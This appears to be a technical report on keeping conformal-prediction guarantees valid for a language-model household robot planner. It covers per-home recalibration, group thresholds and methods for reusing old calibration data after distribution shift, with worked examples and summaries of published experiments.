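| Change | Test of the inputs | Help rate | Audit with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions become vaguer | usually alarms | usually rises | more misses |
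| A new user wants different things in the same words | no change | no change | more misses |
| The provider lowers the temperature | no change | usually falls | often more misses |
| The household buys new plates of a familiar kind | may alarm | little change | little change |

The last row is a false alarm about coverage. A label-free signal is therefore best used to decide when to audit, but the absence of an alarm is no reason to skip an audit. Determining whether coverage has fallen requires labels.

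Changes to the model itself are easier to catch, because an engineer can repeat old questions exactly. The robot could save 50 multiple-choice prompts from calibration, send them to the model every night and compare the confidences with the original ones. Chen and colleagues note that a model reached through a provider's interface can return different scores from one call to the next, so the engineer should first repeat the prompts several times to measure normal variation. Doula and Mühlhäuser infer a model's likely settings from its confidences on a single new question. They compute how large the prediction set would be under each setting's threshold and use the pattern of sizes to identify the likely settings. Their method needs calibration data from every setting it is meant to recognise, while the nightly comparison can also reveal changes that nobody anticipated.

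## Recalibrating in each new environment

When a robot enters a home it has not been calibrated for, or an audit shows that its old threshold no longer fits, the surest remedy is to set a new threshold using that household's own requests. For a 15% error rate and δ = 0.01, the minimum is 29 tasks, which take about 7 to 17 minutes to label. Labelling 400 tasks takes 1.5 to 4 hours, but collecting them takes much longer, since a household that makes ten requests a day needs 40 days to make 400.

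### The procedure

1. The engineer sets up the planner for the home. The prompt may need the names of the rooms, appliances and residents, and perhaps a few example requests.
2. The engineer freezes the planner and records the model version, number format, temperature and prompt. A later change to any of these means starting again.
3. The engineer writes down the target error rate, δ, the number of tasks, the start date and any exclusions.
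4. The household uses the robot. For each sampled request, the robot saves its description of the room, the candidate steps and their confidences.
5. The user tells the robot what they wanted, in their own words, before seeing the candidates. Someone then matches this answer to the candidates and records the label.
6. The engineer computes the scores and takes the threshold at the rank that the planned number of tasks allows.
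7. The engineer logs the threshold and lists the events that will trigger the next calibration.

Staged requests are fine in step 1. *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) studies software agents that explore a building to answer questions about it. In the paper, a user places a few markers in a new room and asks the agent what colour they are. The user already knows the answers, so the agent can adapt its parameters to the room without extra labelling. The paper calls this "calibration", by analogy with a new camera, but the process produces no threshold or guarantee. It also changes the model's confidences, so it has to come before step 2. The marker questions can't serve as calibration tasks, because people rarely ask a household robot about markers.

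The list in step 7 should include a new model, prompt or setting; a move; a new resident; any appliance or habit that accounts for a noticeable share of requests; and a failed audit, such as 14 misses in 60 tasks. An expiry date, perhaps after six months, helps with slow changes that nobody reports.

### What 29 tasks buy

The table scales Ren and colleagues' labelling times for 400 tasks to smaller sets. If the requests are independent, the guaranteed success rate is 85% in all four rows, with δ = 0.01.

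| Tasks | Wait at ten requests a day | Labelling, single steps | Labelling, plans | Threshold | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 3 days | 7 minutes | 17 minutes | highest score | 97% |
| 80 | 8 days | 18 minutes | 48 minutes | 5th-highest | 94% |
| 200 | 20 days | 45 minutes | 2 hours | 19th-highest | 91% |
| 400 | 40 days | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 44th-highest | 89% |

These times don't include set-up or the user's explanations. If a user needs ten seconds to explain each request, 400 requests add about 67 minutes over the 40 days.

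With 29 tasks, the worst score sets the threshold. Suppose that score is 0.96, from a task in which someone called the colander "the spaghetti thing". Every option with a confidence of at least 0.04 then stays in the prediction set. When the user asks for the blue mug, and the planner gives 0.91 to the blue mug and 0.05 to the blue bowl, the robot asks which one they mean. If 400 tasks had given a threshold of 0.62, an option would need a confidence of at least 0.38, and the robot would fetch the mug without asking.

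Half of all calibrations with 29 tasks give coverage above 97.6%. A user who would have accepted 15 failures in 100 tasks typically gets two or three, but has to answer more questions from the robot.

A small set is also sensitive to labelling mistakes. If the score of 0.96 came from a mislabelled task and the next-highest score was 0.81, that one mistake would lower the confidence an option needs from 0.19 to 0.04. But two people can independently label 29 single-step tasks in less than a quarter of an hour in total.

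The engineer can give the household a threshold early and improve it later by planning in advance to compute one at 29, 80, 200 and 400 tasks. The robot then asks fewer questions at each stage. Each threshold has at most a 1% chance of falling short, so the chance that any of the four does is at most 4%. The user must keep stating their intention for every sampled request, including those that the robot now handles alone.

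### Requests that depend on one another

All of this assumes that a household's requests are independent draws from one distribution. Repetition alone doesn't violate it. A family that asks for coffee every morning will fill about a tenth of its calibration set with coffee requests, which is the correct weight if coffee also makes up a tenth of later requests.

Requests are not independent when one makes others more likely. A person who has the robot lay the table will soon want it to clear the table, and a child's cold may lead to three days of requests for water and tissues. If the ten requests of a day have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 400 requests are then equivalent to about 211 independent ones, and 29 requests from three days to about 15. With 15 independent tasks, the chance that the highest score gives less than 85% coverage is about 9%, compared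 with 1% for 29 independent tasks.

Ward and colleagues had a similar problem with the monitor for two-armed robots, because each sensor reading depends on the ones just before it. They smoothed the scores within each run and kept only the highest one, so only whole runs had to be exchangeable. A household version would keep one score per day. Using the day's highest score would make the robot very cautious, but picking one request at random from each day preserves the usual meaning of coverage. Collecting 29 tasks then takes 29 days instead of three. Sampling this way gives quiet and busy days equal weight, and it still assumes the days are independent, which they won't be if the family spends two weeks of the month on holiday.

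A household's own threshold still only guarantees an average over its requests, not protection for each habit. For data with independent repeated measurements, Lee and colleagues construct prediction sets whose stronger guarantee better controls the failure rate for particular inputs. In their simulations, the sets grew considerably when the underlying model fitted the data poorly, but only slightly when it was accurate.

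### Weeks that differ

People may ask a robot for different things in its first weeks than they do later. They might begin by testing it with riddles and showing it off to visitors, and only later give it dull chores. In *Conformal Prediction in Multi-User Settings*, Garcia-Ceja, Garcia-Banuelos and Jourdan (2023) warn more generally that a person's behaviour can change, so a model that works now may not work in future.

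An engineer with 400 labelled requests can check for such a change by computing an unadjusted threshold from the first 200 and counting the misses among the last 200. If nothing has changed, about 30 misses are likely, and 45 or more would occur only about 3% of the time if the requests are independent. Many more than 30 misses suggest that later requests are harder for the planner. The simplest precaution is to decide beforehand to discard the first two weeks of requests. At ten requests a day, collecting 400 tasks then takes 54 days.

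Forty days of constant questions can also teach users to speak more precisely than they will later. To avoid this, the robot could use the manufacturer's threshold while it collects data, and users could label the day's ten requests each evening by explaining them, which would take just over two minutes. But by evening, users will have seen what the robot did and may accept it as what they wanted.

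A better compromise is to calibrate on randomly chosen requests, with the robot immediately asking for labels on one in ten. The labels then come from many different days. At ten requests a day, collecting 29 tasks takes about a month and collecting 400 takes more than a year, so this approach suits small calibration sets.

### One threshold for all homes or one for each

A company with robots in several homes can compute one threshold from the pooled labels, one for each home, or one for each group of similar homes. Chen and colleagues calibrated CPNav on pooled data from 500 episodes in randomly sampled scenes, so every building gets the same threshold.

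The table shows the coverage for each design in four invented homes that use their robots equally often, with a target of 85%, ignoring sampling error. In each home, the scores of the correct steps are spread evenly between 0 and an upper limit, which is low where people speak clearly and high where they don't.

| Home | Upper limit of scores | Pooled threshold (0.70) | Group thresholds (0.57 for flats, 0.81 for houses) | Own threshold |
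|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 0.60 | 100% | 94% | 85% (threshold 0.51) |
| Flat B | 0.75 | 93% | 76% | 85% (0.64) |
| House C | 0.90 | 77% | 89% | 85% (0.77) |
| House D | 1.00 | 70% | 81% | 85% (0.85) |

With the pooled threshold, coverage averages 85% over the four homes. This limits the total number of failures, which helps the company but not the family in house D, whose robot fails twice as often as promised.

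Group thresholds bring the average to 85% within the flats and within the houses. House D gains 11 percentage points, but flat B loses 17 because it is now grouped with only one other home, which is easier. A group guarantee therefore doesn't hold for every home in the group.

Only a threshold calibrated in each home gives every family 85% reliability. Flat A's own threshold is lower, so the robot is somewhat less reliable there but asks fewer questions with several options. If the residents prefer higher reliability, they can choose a lower error rate.

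Smaller calibration sets make the personal guarantee more expensive. Suppose the company labels 100 tasks in each home and adjusts each threshold for δ = 0.01:

| Design | Labels behind each threshold | Average coverage after adjustment | Who can rely on the 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 400 | 89% | The company, for an average request from all four homes |
| Per group | 200 | 91% | The company, for an average request from the group |
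| Per home | 100 | 93% | The family, for an average request of its own |

A family therefore gets its own guarantee, but with about four points of extra caution. None of these thresholds provides a guarantee for a fifth home. That guarantee would require many more calibration homes.

The company can still use other homes' data to improve the planner. For people already in the data, Dunn and colleagues describe a method that uses everyone's observations to compute the scores, which may give smaller prediction sets. A household planner could include examples from other homes in its prompt and still set its threshold using data from one home.

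For a home with fewer than 29 labels, Mallick and colleagues' method combines the labels with data from other homes. It calibrates on the other homes that have supplied more tasks than the new one, and trains the underlying predictor on the rest of those homes. If no home has supplied more, it calibrates only on the half of the new home's tasks that it did not use to adapt the scores. The method also assumes that the tasks within each home are independent draws, so bursts of related requests and changes over time can void this guarantee too.

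### One threshold for each kind of request

Setting a separate threshold for each group of tasks is called Mondrian conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, explains that the name honours the painter Piet Mondrian. Each calibration task belongs to exactly one group, and the engineer applies the ordinary rank rule within each group. Coverage then reaches the target in every group, on average over calibration sets. The usual proof applies because sorting exchangeable tasks by a fixed rule leaves the tasks within each group exchangeable.

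Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that nobody uses the calibration data to choose the groups. An engineer may group homes by the number of residents, but using the scores to group the difficult homes together and then calibrating on the same scores would violate this assumption. If a group has no calibration tasks, its threshold is infinite, so the robot asks about every request in that group, which is a sensible default for a new kind of request.

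Groups are also useful within one home. According to the review, each group can have its own error level, so a family could accept a 20% error rate for snack requests but only 5% for stove requests. At one stove request a day, the household would need about 90 days to collect enough tasks to set the threshold for the 5% level.

The engineer can group tasks by the correct step as well as by the request, which helps when the user's words don't reveal whether the stove will be involved. The robot compares each candidate step with the threshold for that kind of step, so "put the pan on the stove" has to pass the stove threshold and "put the pan in the sink" has to pass the threshold for other steps. When the user does want a stove step, the prediction set contains it at least as often as guaranteed. But this guarantee doesn't limit how often the robot uses the stove when the user wanted something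 else. To limit those failures, the engineer has to group tasks by something the robot knows beforehand, such as whether any candidate step involves the stove.

Some requests belong to two groups, such as a request from a child that involves the stove. Mondrian prediction doesn't allow such overlaps, but *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) presents a method that does. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to partial membership, which is useful when the robot can't be sure who is speaking. A simpler solution is to compute a threshold for each group from all of its tasks, then use the higher one for requests in both. This keeps both guarantees, but the robot will ask more questions.

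Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a way to limit the error rate for groups that nobody has defined. If a group makes up at least a tenth of all requests, its error rate can be at most ten times the overall rate. Calibrating for an overall error rate of 1.5% therefore keeps the rate for every such group to at most 15%. They prove that, for inputs that vary continuously, no method that protects all groups of this size can do much better.

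With δ = 0.01, this guarantee requires at least 305 labels, and with 305 the highest score becomes the threshold for everyone. If the groups are ten homes that use their robots equally often, 29 labels from each home would be enough to set ten separate thresholds. That is 290 labels in total, 15 fewer than for the shared threshold, and most homes would have a lower threshold and get fewer questions from their robots.

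### Evidence from real users

No published study seems to have recalibrated a language-model planner, or any other household robot that plans its own tasks, for each home or user. Ren and colleagues only envisioned doing this. The best evidence on personal thresholds comes from research on phones.

Garcia-Ceja and colleagues trained software to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from a phone's motion sensor. They trained it on other people's data, then compared thresholds calibrated on those people with thresholds calibrated on the phone's user. The target coverage was 95%, and the data came from 16 people.

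| Type of model | Calibrated on other people: coverage | Average options in the set | Calibrated on the user: coverage | Average options in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 93.9% | 2.07 | 95.6% | 2.27 |
| Random forest | 88.8% | 1.39 | 96.3% | 2.04 |
| Support vector machine | 91.8% | 1.70 | 95.5% | 1.95 |
| Nearest neighbours | 88.0% | 2.97 | 99.9% | 5.97 |

All four models fell short of the target coverage when calibrated on other people's data but met it with the user's own, even though each user had only about 90 examples on average, compared with roughly 1,080 in the pooled sets. Using the user's own data also made the prediction sets larger in every case, and a household robot with larger sets would ask more questions.

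The nearest-neighbours model produced sets containing nearly all six activities, probably because of how it calculates confidence. Its confidence in an activity is the share of similar training examples with that activity, so the correct activity can easily get a confidence of zero and a score of 1. If this happens in more than about 5% of a user's calibration examples, the threshold is 1 and every option stays in the set.

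A robot planner can have the same problem. Ren and colleagues tested a rule that measured confidence in an option by how often the language model chose it in 20 runs with different examples in the prompt. In some scenarios, the model never chose the correct option, so that option got a confidence of zero. An engineer should check for such scores before asking a family to label anything, because if such scores are common, no number of labels will produce a useful threshold.

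The phone results probably overstate how well personal calibration works. Each user's calibration and test examples came from the same data collection, so the experiment doesn't show whether a threshold still works weeks later. Garcia-Ceja and colleagues also kept only users with at least five examples of every activity, which excluded 20 of the 36 users. Calibrating a robot for a household that rarely uses it would be similarly hard.

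The closest robot experiment used Zhao and colleagues' joystick-controlled arm, which adapts its prediction ranges to one person. In a cup-grasping test, a researcher played a new user who picked the cup up by the lip, as in half of the training demonstrations. The network's own ranges covered 52.7% of the intended movements, compared with 92.6% with adaptive calibration and a target of 90%. So personal calibration can help even when a user behaves like the people in the training data. But the 92.6% was measured while the arm received the correct movement after every step and kept adjusting its ranges, whereas a household robot with a fixed threshold has to work without such constant feedback.

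## Reusing old calibration data after a change

An engineer with 400 labelled tasks from before a change can often still use them. The methods for reusing them replace new labels with an assumption, such as that only the mix of requests has changed. A new set needs only 29 tasks for a 15% error rate, so reuse is mainly useful when the target error rate is lower or when the robot has to work before any new labels exist. The published tests described here used image classifiers, question answering, a simulated vehicle, a stair-climbing robot, a robot arm and various statistical datasets, but none used a language-model robot planner. The household examples are calculations with invented scores.

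### Weighting old tasks when only the mix changes

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapted conformal prediction to cases where some inputs become more common and others less, but each input still has the same correct answer with the same probability. Every old task gets the weight

w = probability of its input in the new setting / probability of its input in the old setting

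The threshold is the lowest score at which the weights of all scores up to that point add up to at least

(1 − ε) × (sum of all old weights + weight of the new task)

If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary rank rule.

Suppose that 320 of 400 calibration instructions were clear and 80 were vague, and that users now give clear and vague instructions equally often. Each clear instruction gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each vague one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weights of the 400 calibration instructions add up to 400. At a 15% error rate, the sum has to reach 0.85 × 400.625 = 340.5 if the new instruction is clear and 0.85 × 402.5 = 342.1 if it is vague.

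| Threshold | Clear tasks covered (of 320) | Vague tasks covered (of 80) | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 305 | 36 | 280.6 |
| 0.83 | 314 | 57 | 338.8 |
| 0.84 | 314 | 58 | 341.3 |
| 0.85 | 314 | 59 | 343.8 |

The ordinary threshold was 0.62, the 341st-lowest score, which would cover only about 70% of tasks in the new mix. The weighted threshold is 0.84 for clear instructions and 0.85 for vague ones, which brings coverage back to about 85%. An option now needs a confidence of only about 0.16 to stay in the prediction set, down from 0.38, so the robot will ask more questions about clear instructions too.

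Weighting makes the threshold depend more on a few tasks. Tibshirani and colleagues measure this with a common approximation, the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

In the example, this is 400² / (320 × 0.625² + 80 × 2.5²) = 160,000 / 625 = 256. The 400 tasks give a threshold about as steady as 256 tasks drawn from the new mix would. If 80% of the new instructions were vague, the figure would fall to about 123.

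The guarantee is marginal. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows how to get a dataset-conditional guarantee by running the weighted method at a stricter level. Such guarantees can require much more calibration data when the largest weight is large. In one of the paper's examples, a rare group of inputs becomes about 21 times as common, and a bound based on the largest weight cuts the effective size of the calibration set by the same factor. For the two instruction types, an engineer could use the ordinary adjustment for 256 tasks, which lowers the error level to about 10%, but this approximation is unproven.

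Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighting on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They created an artificial shift and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, and weighting with the true probabilities covered 90.8%. Coverage varied more between repetitions than it did without a shift, by the amount expected from the smaller effective sample size.

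### Where the weights come from

An engineer rarely knows the new probabilities, but can estimate them without labels. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, that input's weight is p/(1 − p). In the noise experiment, average coverage was 91.0% with each of two kinds of classifier.

Those measurements had only five features. A household robot's input is a whole room description plus an instruction, and a classifier could easily learn to recognise the kitchen. Suppose it gave every old task a 0.01 probability of being new and every new task 0.99. The 400 old tasks would then have a combined weight of about 4 and the new task a weight of 99, so the threshold would be infinite and the robot would ask for help with every task.

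Weighting by one relevant property, such as whether the instruction is vague, is much easier. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a case in which one hospital has complete, labelled records. A second hospital shares its patients' records without labels and without one sensitive characteristic, but reveals what fraction of its patients have that characteristic. That fraction is enough to calculate the weights if patients with the same characteristic are otherwise alike in both hospitals. Similarly, a family would only have to tell a robot company what share of its instructions are vague, and could keep the instructions private. This assumes that vague instructions in the home are like those in the calibration set.

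A wrong estimate of the share of vague instructions can break the guarantee. If the engineer assumes that half of the instructions are vague when 80% are, a threshold of 0.84 covers only about 78% of tasks. Barber and colleagues point out that weights calculated from the inputs can also invalidate a calibration that was still valid, if the engineer corrects for a shift that never happened. Weighting can't help with an air fryer that no old task mentions, because there is no old score to weight.

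If the planner can reliably recognise vague instructions, separate thresholds for the two types are simpler than weighting because they don't require estimating each type's share. Weighting is more useful when there are many types with only a few old tasks each.

### When the same request has a new correct answer

Weighting fails when a new flatmate wants the soda in the middle drawer and the old user wanted it in the top one. Suppose such requests make up 10% of all tasks before and after the flatmate moves in, and the planner gives the top drawer a confidence of 0.95. The inputs are as common as before, so every weight is 1 and the threshold remains 0.62. The old scores for these tasks were 0.05, but the new ones are at least 0.95. The threshold therefore covered all of these tasks before the move and covers none of them after it, so coverage drops by 10 percentage points.

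Some changes in the answers are predictable enough to correct for. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe weighting for label shift, in which some correct answers become more common but each still goes with the same kinds of input. For example, a family may want cold drinks twice as often in summer but still ask for them in the same ways. The engineer then weights each old task by how much more common its correct answer has become.

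Wang and Qiao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift*, allow for less predictable changes by combining many old labels with a few new ones. They assume that the change preserves a ranking, so a request that was more likely than another to mean the top drawer must still be more likely to mean it afterwards. This could hold if a flatmate starts using the top drawer less for everything, but not if they swap the contents of the two drawers.

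In simulations with three possible answers, they used 1,500 old labelled examples and 300 new ones, with a coverage target of 90%. With estimated weights, and averaged over shifts of different sizes, their method covered 90.3% of new cases, weighting the old data alone covered 81.1%, and calibrating on the new data alone covered 88.5%. Ordinary conformal prediction on new data should reach 90% on average, so the last figure is surprising. The formula they give for it rounds the threshold in the direction that lowers coverage, which probably explains much of the shortfall. The simulations therefore show that weighting old data isn't enough when answers change, but they are weaker evidence that old labels add much to 300 new ones.

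### Giving older tasks less weight

An engineer may suspect that recent tasks are more relevant without knowing what has changed. Barber and colleagues let the engineer choose a weight between 0 and 1 for each task before seeing the data. The new task has a weight of 1, and the threshold is again a weighted one. They prove that coverage is at least

1 − ε − (w₁d₁ + … + w_N d_N) / (1 + w₁ + … + w_N)

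Here dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores would change if task i and the new task swapped places. If the tasks are independent and the total variation distance between the two tasks' distributions is t, then dᵢ is at most 2t − t². With equal weights, this generalizes the limit on coverage lost in a move.

Suppose 300 of 400 labelled tasks date from before a change that moved the distribution by 0.20, and the other 100 from after it. Each old task then has a dᵢ of at most 0.36.

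| Weight of each old task | Largest possible loss of coverage | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 points | 400 |
| 0.1 | 8 points | 164 |
| 0 | none | 100 |

With 100 recent labels, dropping the old tasks is safest, because 100 are enough for a 15% error rate. Weights are more useful when a household changes gradually, with no clear point for dropping old tasks. The engineer could multiply a task's weight by 0.99 for every newer task. If the distance grows by 0.0002 with each task, the largest possible loss over 400 tasks falls from 8 points with equal weights to just under 4.

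In practice nobody knows the distances, so the bound can help in choosing weights but can't provide a coverage figure to promise a user. The weighted method's main attraction is that fixed weights preserve the guarantee if nothing has changed. Barber and colleagues also tested the method on electricity use in Australia, where the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell well below the 90% target for a long stretch, while that of the weighted version stayed close to it.

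### When nobody knows the new mix

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* deals with a new mix of familiar kinds of task in unknown proportions. It trains a classifier on the inputs to estimate which kind each new task is. If λₖ is the estimated share of kind k, nₖ the number of old tasks of that kind, and mₖ(q) the number of those with a score of at most q, the threshold is the lowest q for which

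λ₁ × m₁(q)/(n₁ + 1) + λ₂ × m₂(q)/(n₂ + 1) + … ≥ 1 − ε

An engineer can obtain the shares by averaging the classifier's estimates over a batch of unlabelled new tasks. In the earlier example, if the average were half clear and half vague, the threshold would be 0.85, almost the same as with known shares. Alternatively, the planner can use the estimate for each task separately. An instruction with an estimated 90% chance of being vague then gets a higher threshold, which covers about 68 of the 80 old vague tasks.

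The paper tested both versions on photographs from 26 groups, with 100 random mixtures of the groups and a target of 90%. The results for one image classifier were:

| Method | Average coverage | Standard deviation between mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threshold | 90.5% | 2.6 points |
| Shares estimated for each photograph | 91.0% | 0.9 points |
| Shares estimated for the whole batch | 91.2% | 0.6 points |
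| True shares known | 91.2% | 0.6 points |

The ordinary threshold looks fine on average because the mixtures that were easier than the calibration data offset the harder ones. But each family has only one mixture, so the standard deviation matters more than the average. With milder shifts, the ordinary threshold's standard deviation was only 1.1 points, so there was less for adapting to improve.

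The proofs require a classifier whose estimated shares are right on average in every mixture the robot might meet. Using a separate estimate for each task also requires the estimates to be right at every level of confidence within each mixture. A classifier that learned to recognise vague instructions in old homes might not meet either condition in a new one. Like weighting, the method also can't handle a kind of task that is missing from the old data, or a flatmate with different preferences.

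A third version needs no groups. It keeps only the 5% or 10% of old tasks whose inputs are most similar to the new one, and gives more weight to the closer matches. It kept coverage near the target in most mixtures of photographs, but this hasn't been proven for unknown groups. The paper also used this version to flag false answers from a language model to trivia and mathematics questions. The share of false answers it caught varied less between mixtures than with an ordinary threshold. Of these tests, this is the closest to a language-model planner, but the model didn't plan or control a robot.

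For a household with 400 old tasks, keeping 5% would leave only 20. That is just enough for a marginal guarantee at a 5% error rate in ordinary calibration, so a household version would need many more old tasks.

### Adding a safety margin

Robust conformal prediction protects against every new distribution within a chosen distance of the old one. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, give a formula that allows for two kinds of change together. A fraction r of the scores may change by any amount, and all the others may move by up to s. The robust threshold is

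the old score at level (1 − β + r), plus s

where β = ε + (ε − r − 2)/N. The level is the share of old scores that must lie at or below the chosen one. For 400 tasks and a 15% error rate, this gives:

| Fraction r that may change freely | Threshold before adding s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 342nd-lowest score |
| 5% | 362nd |
| 10% | 382nd |
| 13% | 394th |
| 15% | infinite, so the robot always asks |

The margin counts against the allowed error rate, so if 15% of tasks might change in the worst possible way, a 15% error rate leaves no room for ordinary mistakes. The other part of the margin, s, suits small changes that affect every score, such as a model update that moves each confidence by at most 0.03.

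Rahaman and colleagues applied the method to a simulated vehicle that has to avoid two moving obstacles in a two-lane corridor. They created ten environments in which the obstacles moved slightly faster than in calibration and headed for destinations further and further to the side. In each environment, the vehicle first observes how fast the obstacles move sideways, and a generative model then produces artificial calibration scores to match. They trained this model on five of the environments and tested it on the other five.

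They compared four ways to set the threshold, with a coverage target of 90%:

- With the original calibration data, the vehicle often violated its safety limits when it planned its whole route at the start.
- With artificial scores and no margin, it still had some violations.
- With a margin estimated from test data, it kept to the coverage target and was almost always safe in all ten environments.
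- With a margin calculated from the generative model's error, it did equally well.

The vehicle had fewer collisions when it could replan at every step, even where coverage was poor. Replanning may not help a household robot in the same way, because it can't undo damage such as a melted bowl. Each planning step took less than half a second when it included generating 500 to 1,000 artificial scores, compared with 42 milliseconds for planning alone.

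Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that the distance can't be known without prior knowledge. If some data from the new environment exist, they estimate the distance from those data or from the generative model's error on them. If none exist, they borrow data from the most similar known environments. They also mention tuning the distance by trial and error. Setting the margin therefore requires either some labelled data from the new setting or a guess.

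The proof also does not fully support the margin calculated in the experiment. That margin requires a limit on the largest difference between the true and artificial scores (the ∞-Wasserstein distance), but the bound on the generative model's error limits only a kind of average difference (the 2-Wasserstein distance). The largest difference can be much greater, so the measured coverage is better evidence for that variant than the proof.

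A household version could, for example, count the similar objects in the room and generate requests to match. Someone would still have to check the artificial scores against real ones, and by then the engineer may already have the 29 labels needed for a new threshold.

### Making the old data broader

An engineer can also add harder versions of the old tasks instead of adding a margin to the threshold. *ELLIPSE* (Dong, Chung and colleagues, 2026) does this for a four-legged robot that climbs stairs. The robot predicts its next five waypoints (positions half a metre apart) and surrounds each with a region that should contain the correct position 90% of the time.

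People had steered the robot up the stairs to provide the data, so the recordings showed it mostly in good positions. For each recorded moment, Dong and colleagues computed what the robot's laser scanner would have measured from eight slightly different positions, up to 20 centimetres to the side and turned by up to 30 degrees. They could calculate the correct waypoints from the recorded path, so nobody had to label anything new.

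They calibrated on two staircases and tested on two others. These are averages over the five waypoints during normal operation:

| Model trained on | Calibrated on | Coverage | Average area of the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | Original data | 59% | 0.31 m² |
| Original data | Broader data | 82% | 0.71 m² |
| Broader data | Broader data | 90% | 0.47 m² |

Broader calibration data raised coverage by 23 percentage points but more than doubled the size of the prediction regions. A household robot with larger prediction sets would ask more questions. Training the model on the broader data as well gave better coverage with smaller regions, because the model had become more reliable away from the recorded path. With this model, the robot needed a person to step in once across four staircases, compared with eight times without the broader training.

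Dong and colleagues' main method fits a curve that converts the model's stated probabilities into observed ones. It isn't conformal prediction and has no comparable guarantee. They assume that errors are about as large in use as in calibration. They also compared an online conformal method that received the correct waypoints throughout the test, which a robot on a real staircase wouldn't have. When it started from the original data, this method achieved 86% coverage with regions of 0.76 m².

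For a household robot, the equivalent would be to reword old instructions or add a second mug to old room descriptions. If the recorded goal still applies, the old label often does too. The resulting guarantee covers the artificial mix of original and altered tasks, which may be harder or easier than the real mix. Variants of one request aren't independent tasks, so 400 requests with eight variants each still count as a sample of 400.

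### Updating the threshold during use

The remaining methods start from the old threshold and correct it as answers come in. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the rule that the joystick-controlled arm later used. After each task, the robot changes its working error level:

new level = old level + γ × (ε − miss)

As before, a miss counts as 1 and a covered task as 0. The step size γ was 0.005 for the arm.

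Gibbs and Candès prove that after T tasks, the share of misses differs from ε by at most

(max(first level, 1 − first level) + γ) / (γT)

The proof makes no assumption about the tasks. If the level falls below 0, the prediction set contains every option, so the next task can't be a miss and the level rises again. If it rises above 1, the set is empty, so the next task is a miss and the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. A long-run miss rate above or below the target would push it out of this range.

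The step size involves a trade-off. With a first level and target of 15%:

| Step size γ | Tasks until the average is within 5 points of 15% | Change in the level after one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3,420 | −0.4 points |
| 0.05 | 360 | −4.3 points |

With the larger steps, four misses in a row lower the level from 15% to −2%. The robot then offers every option on each of the next three tasks. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 and found that much smaller steps behaved almost like a fixed threshold.

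They tested the rule on forecasts of how strongly share prices would fluctuate from day to day, with a target of 90%. The adaptive method performed well for all 12 shares. They show four in detail because the fixed method clearly failed on them. One is the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose fluctuations the fixed method failed to cover during the 2008 financial crisis.

The guarantee applies to the long-run average, not to the next task. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual one for this reason. A robot could fail on 40% of requests in the week after a flatmate moves in and still meet its target by asking about nearly everything later. A robot that offered every option for 85 tasks out of 100 and none for the other 15 would meet a 15% error target exactly, without using the planner's confidence.

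Few users would supply the correct answer after every task, as this rule requires, so *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* adapts it to occasional feedback from a person. It adjusts the threshold directly:

new threshold = old threshold + (γ/p) × (miss − ε)

The robot makes this change only when it receives an answer, which happens with probability p. Dividing by p compensates for the tasks without an answer, so if the user answers one time in ten, each answer counts ten times.

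For scores between 0 and 1 and a constant step size, the paper's bound on the difference from ε is (1 + γ/p)/(γT). With p at 10% and γ at 0.05, the bound falls to five percentage points after 600 requests, or two months at ten requests a day. But a single observed miss raises the threshold by 0.43, nearly half its range. With γ at 0.005, a miss raises the threshold by only 0.04, but the bound takes 4,200 requests, or about 14 months, to fall to five percentage points.

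The paper states this bound without qualification, but it can only hold on average over the random timing of the answers. A user might happen to give no answers during a long run of failures. Even without such bad luck, 600 requests would yield only about 60 answers, too few to reliably measure a failure rate of 15% to within five points. The paper also warns that robots work for limited periods, while its guarantee is about the long run.

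The probability p must also be known and must not depend on whether the robot was right, though it may depend on the request and on what happened earlier. Labels from complaints don't meet these conditions because people complain mostly about mistakes, which is a form of the bias in labels gained by asking. A robot that asks for the correct answer after a random tenth of its tasks would meet them.

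In tests of the method, a seven-jointed robot arm learned to wipe a drawn line off a surface with a sponge. Its teacher first wiped in a straight line and later switched to a zigzag. After the switch, the robot's uncertainty rose and it asked for more help than a comparison method did, which let it learn the new movement faster. When the teacher kept to the same movement, the robot rarely asked for help. This is encouraging for households where habits change, but the robot was learning a continuous movement and could get feedback many times during one task, so a planner that gets ten requests a day would adapt far more slowly.

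### Comparing the methods

The table assumes a set of labelled tasks from before the change.

| Method | New labels needed | Assumption | Guarantee | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by input (Tibshirani and colleagues) | None | Only the frequency of inputs has changed, by known ratios | Target coverage, on average over calibration sets and tasks | Aircraft noise |
| Old and new labels together (Wang and Qiao) | A few | Requests keep their ranking for each answer, and the weights are known | Target coverage, on average over calibration sets and tasks | Simulated and health data |
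| Fixed weights (Barber and colleagues) | Some recent ones, if old tasks no longer fit | Highly weighted tasks resemble the next one | Target coverage minus a weighted distance | Electricity use and elections |
| Unknown mixtures (*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*) | None | Familiar kinds of task and accurate estimates of their shares | Target coverage in each mixture | Image classifiers; a version without proof on language-model answers |
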